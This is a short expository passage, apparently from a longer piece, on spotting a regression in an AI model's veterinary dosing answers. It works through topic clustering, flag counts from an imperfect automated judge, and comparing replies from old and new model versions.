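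A column for broad topics would help a little. If "pets and animals" accounts for 2% of traffic, its failure rate rises to 7.25%.

In a sample of 100,000 conversations, about 100 would involve these doses, and a topic map could put them in one cluster. The imperfect judge would flag about 40 of them, compared with 13 in an ordinary cluster of that size. With 1,000 clusters on the map, chance would seldom give any other cluster of that size many more than 25 flags. The engineer could learn what the conversations had in common from the cluster's title, but not from any server record.

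The example assumes that the judge grades veterinary doses as accurately as it grades other subjects. If it doesn't, it may miss the errors in that cluster. In that case, an operator could send the same questions to the old and new versions and sort the differing replies by topic. Veterinary doses would stand out as a topic on which the versions disagree, and a vet could check which version is right.
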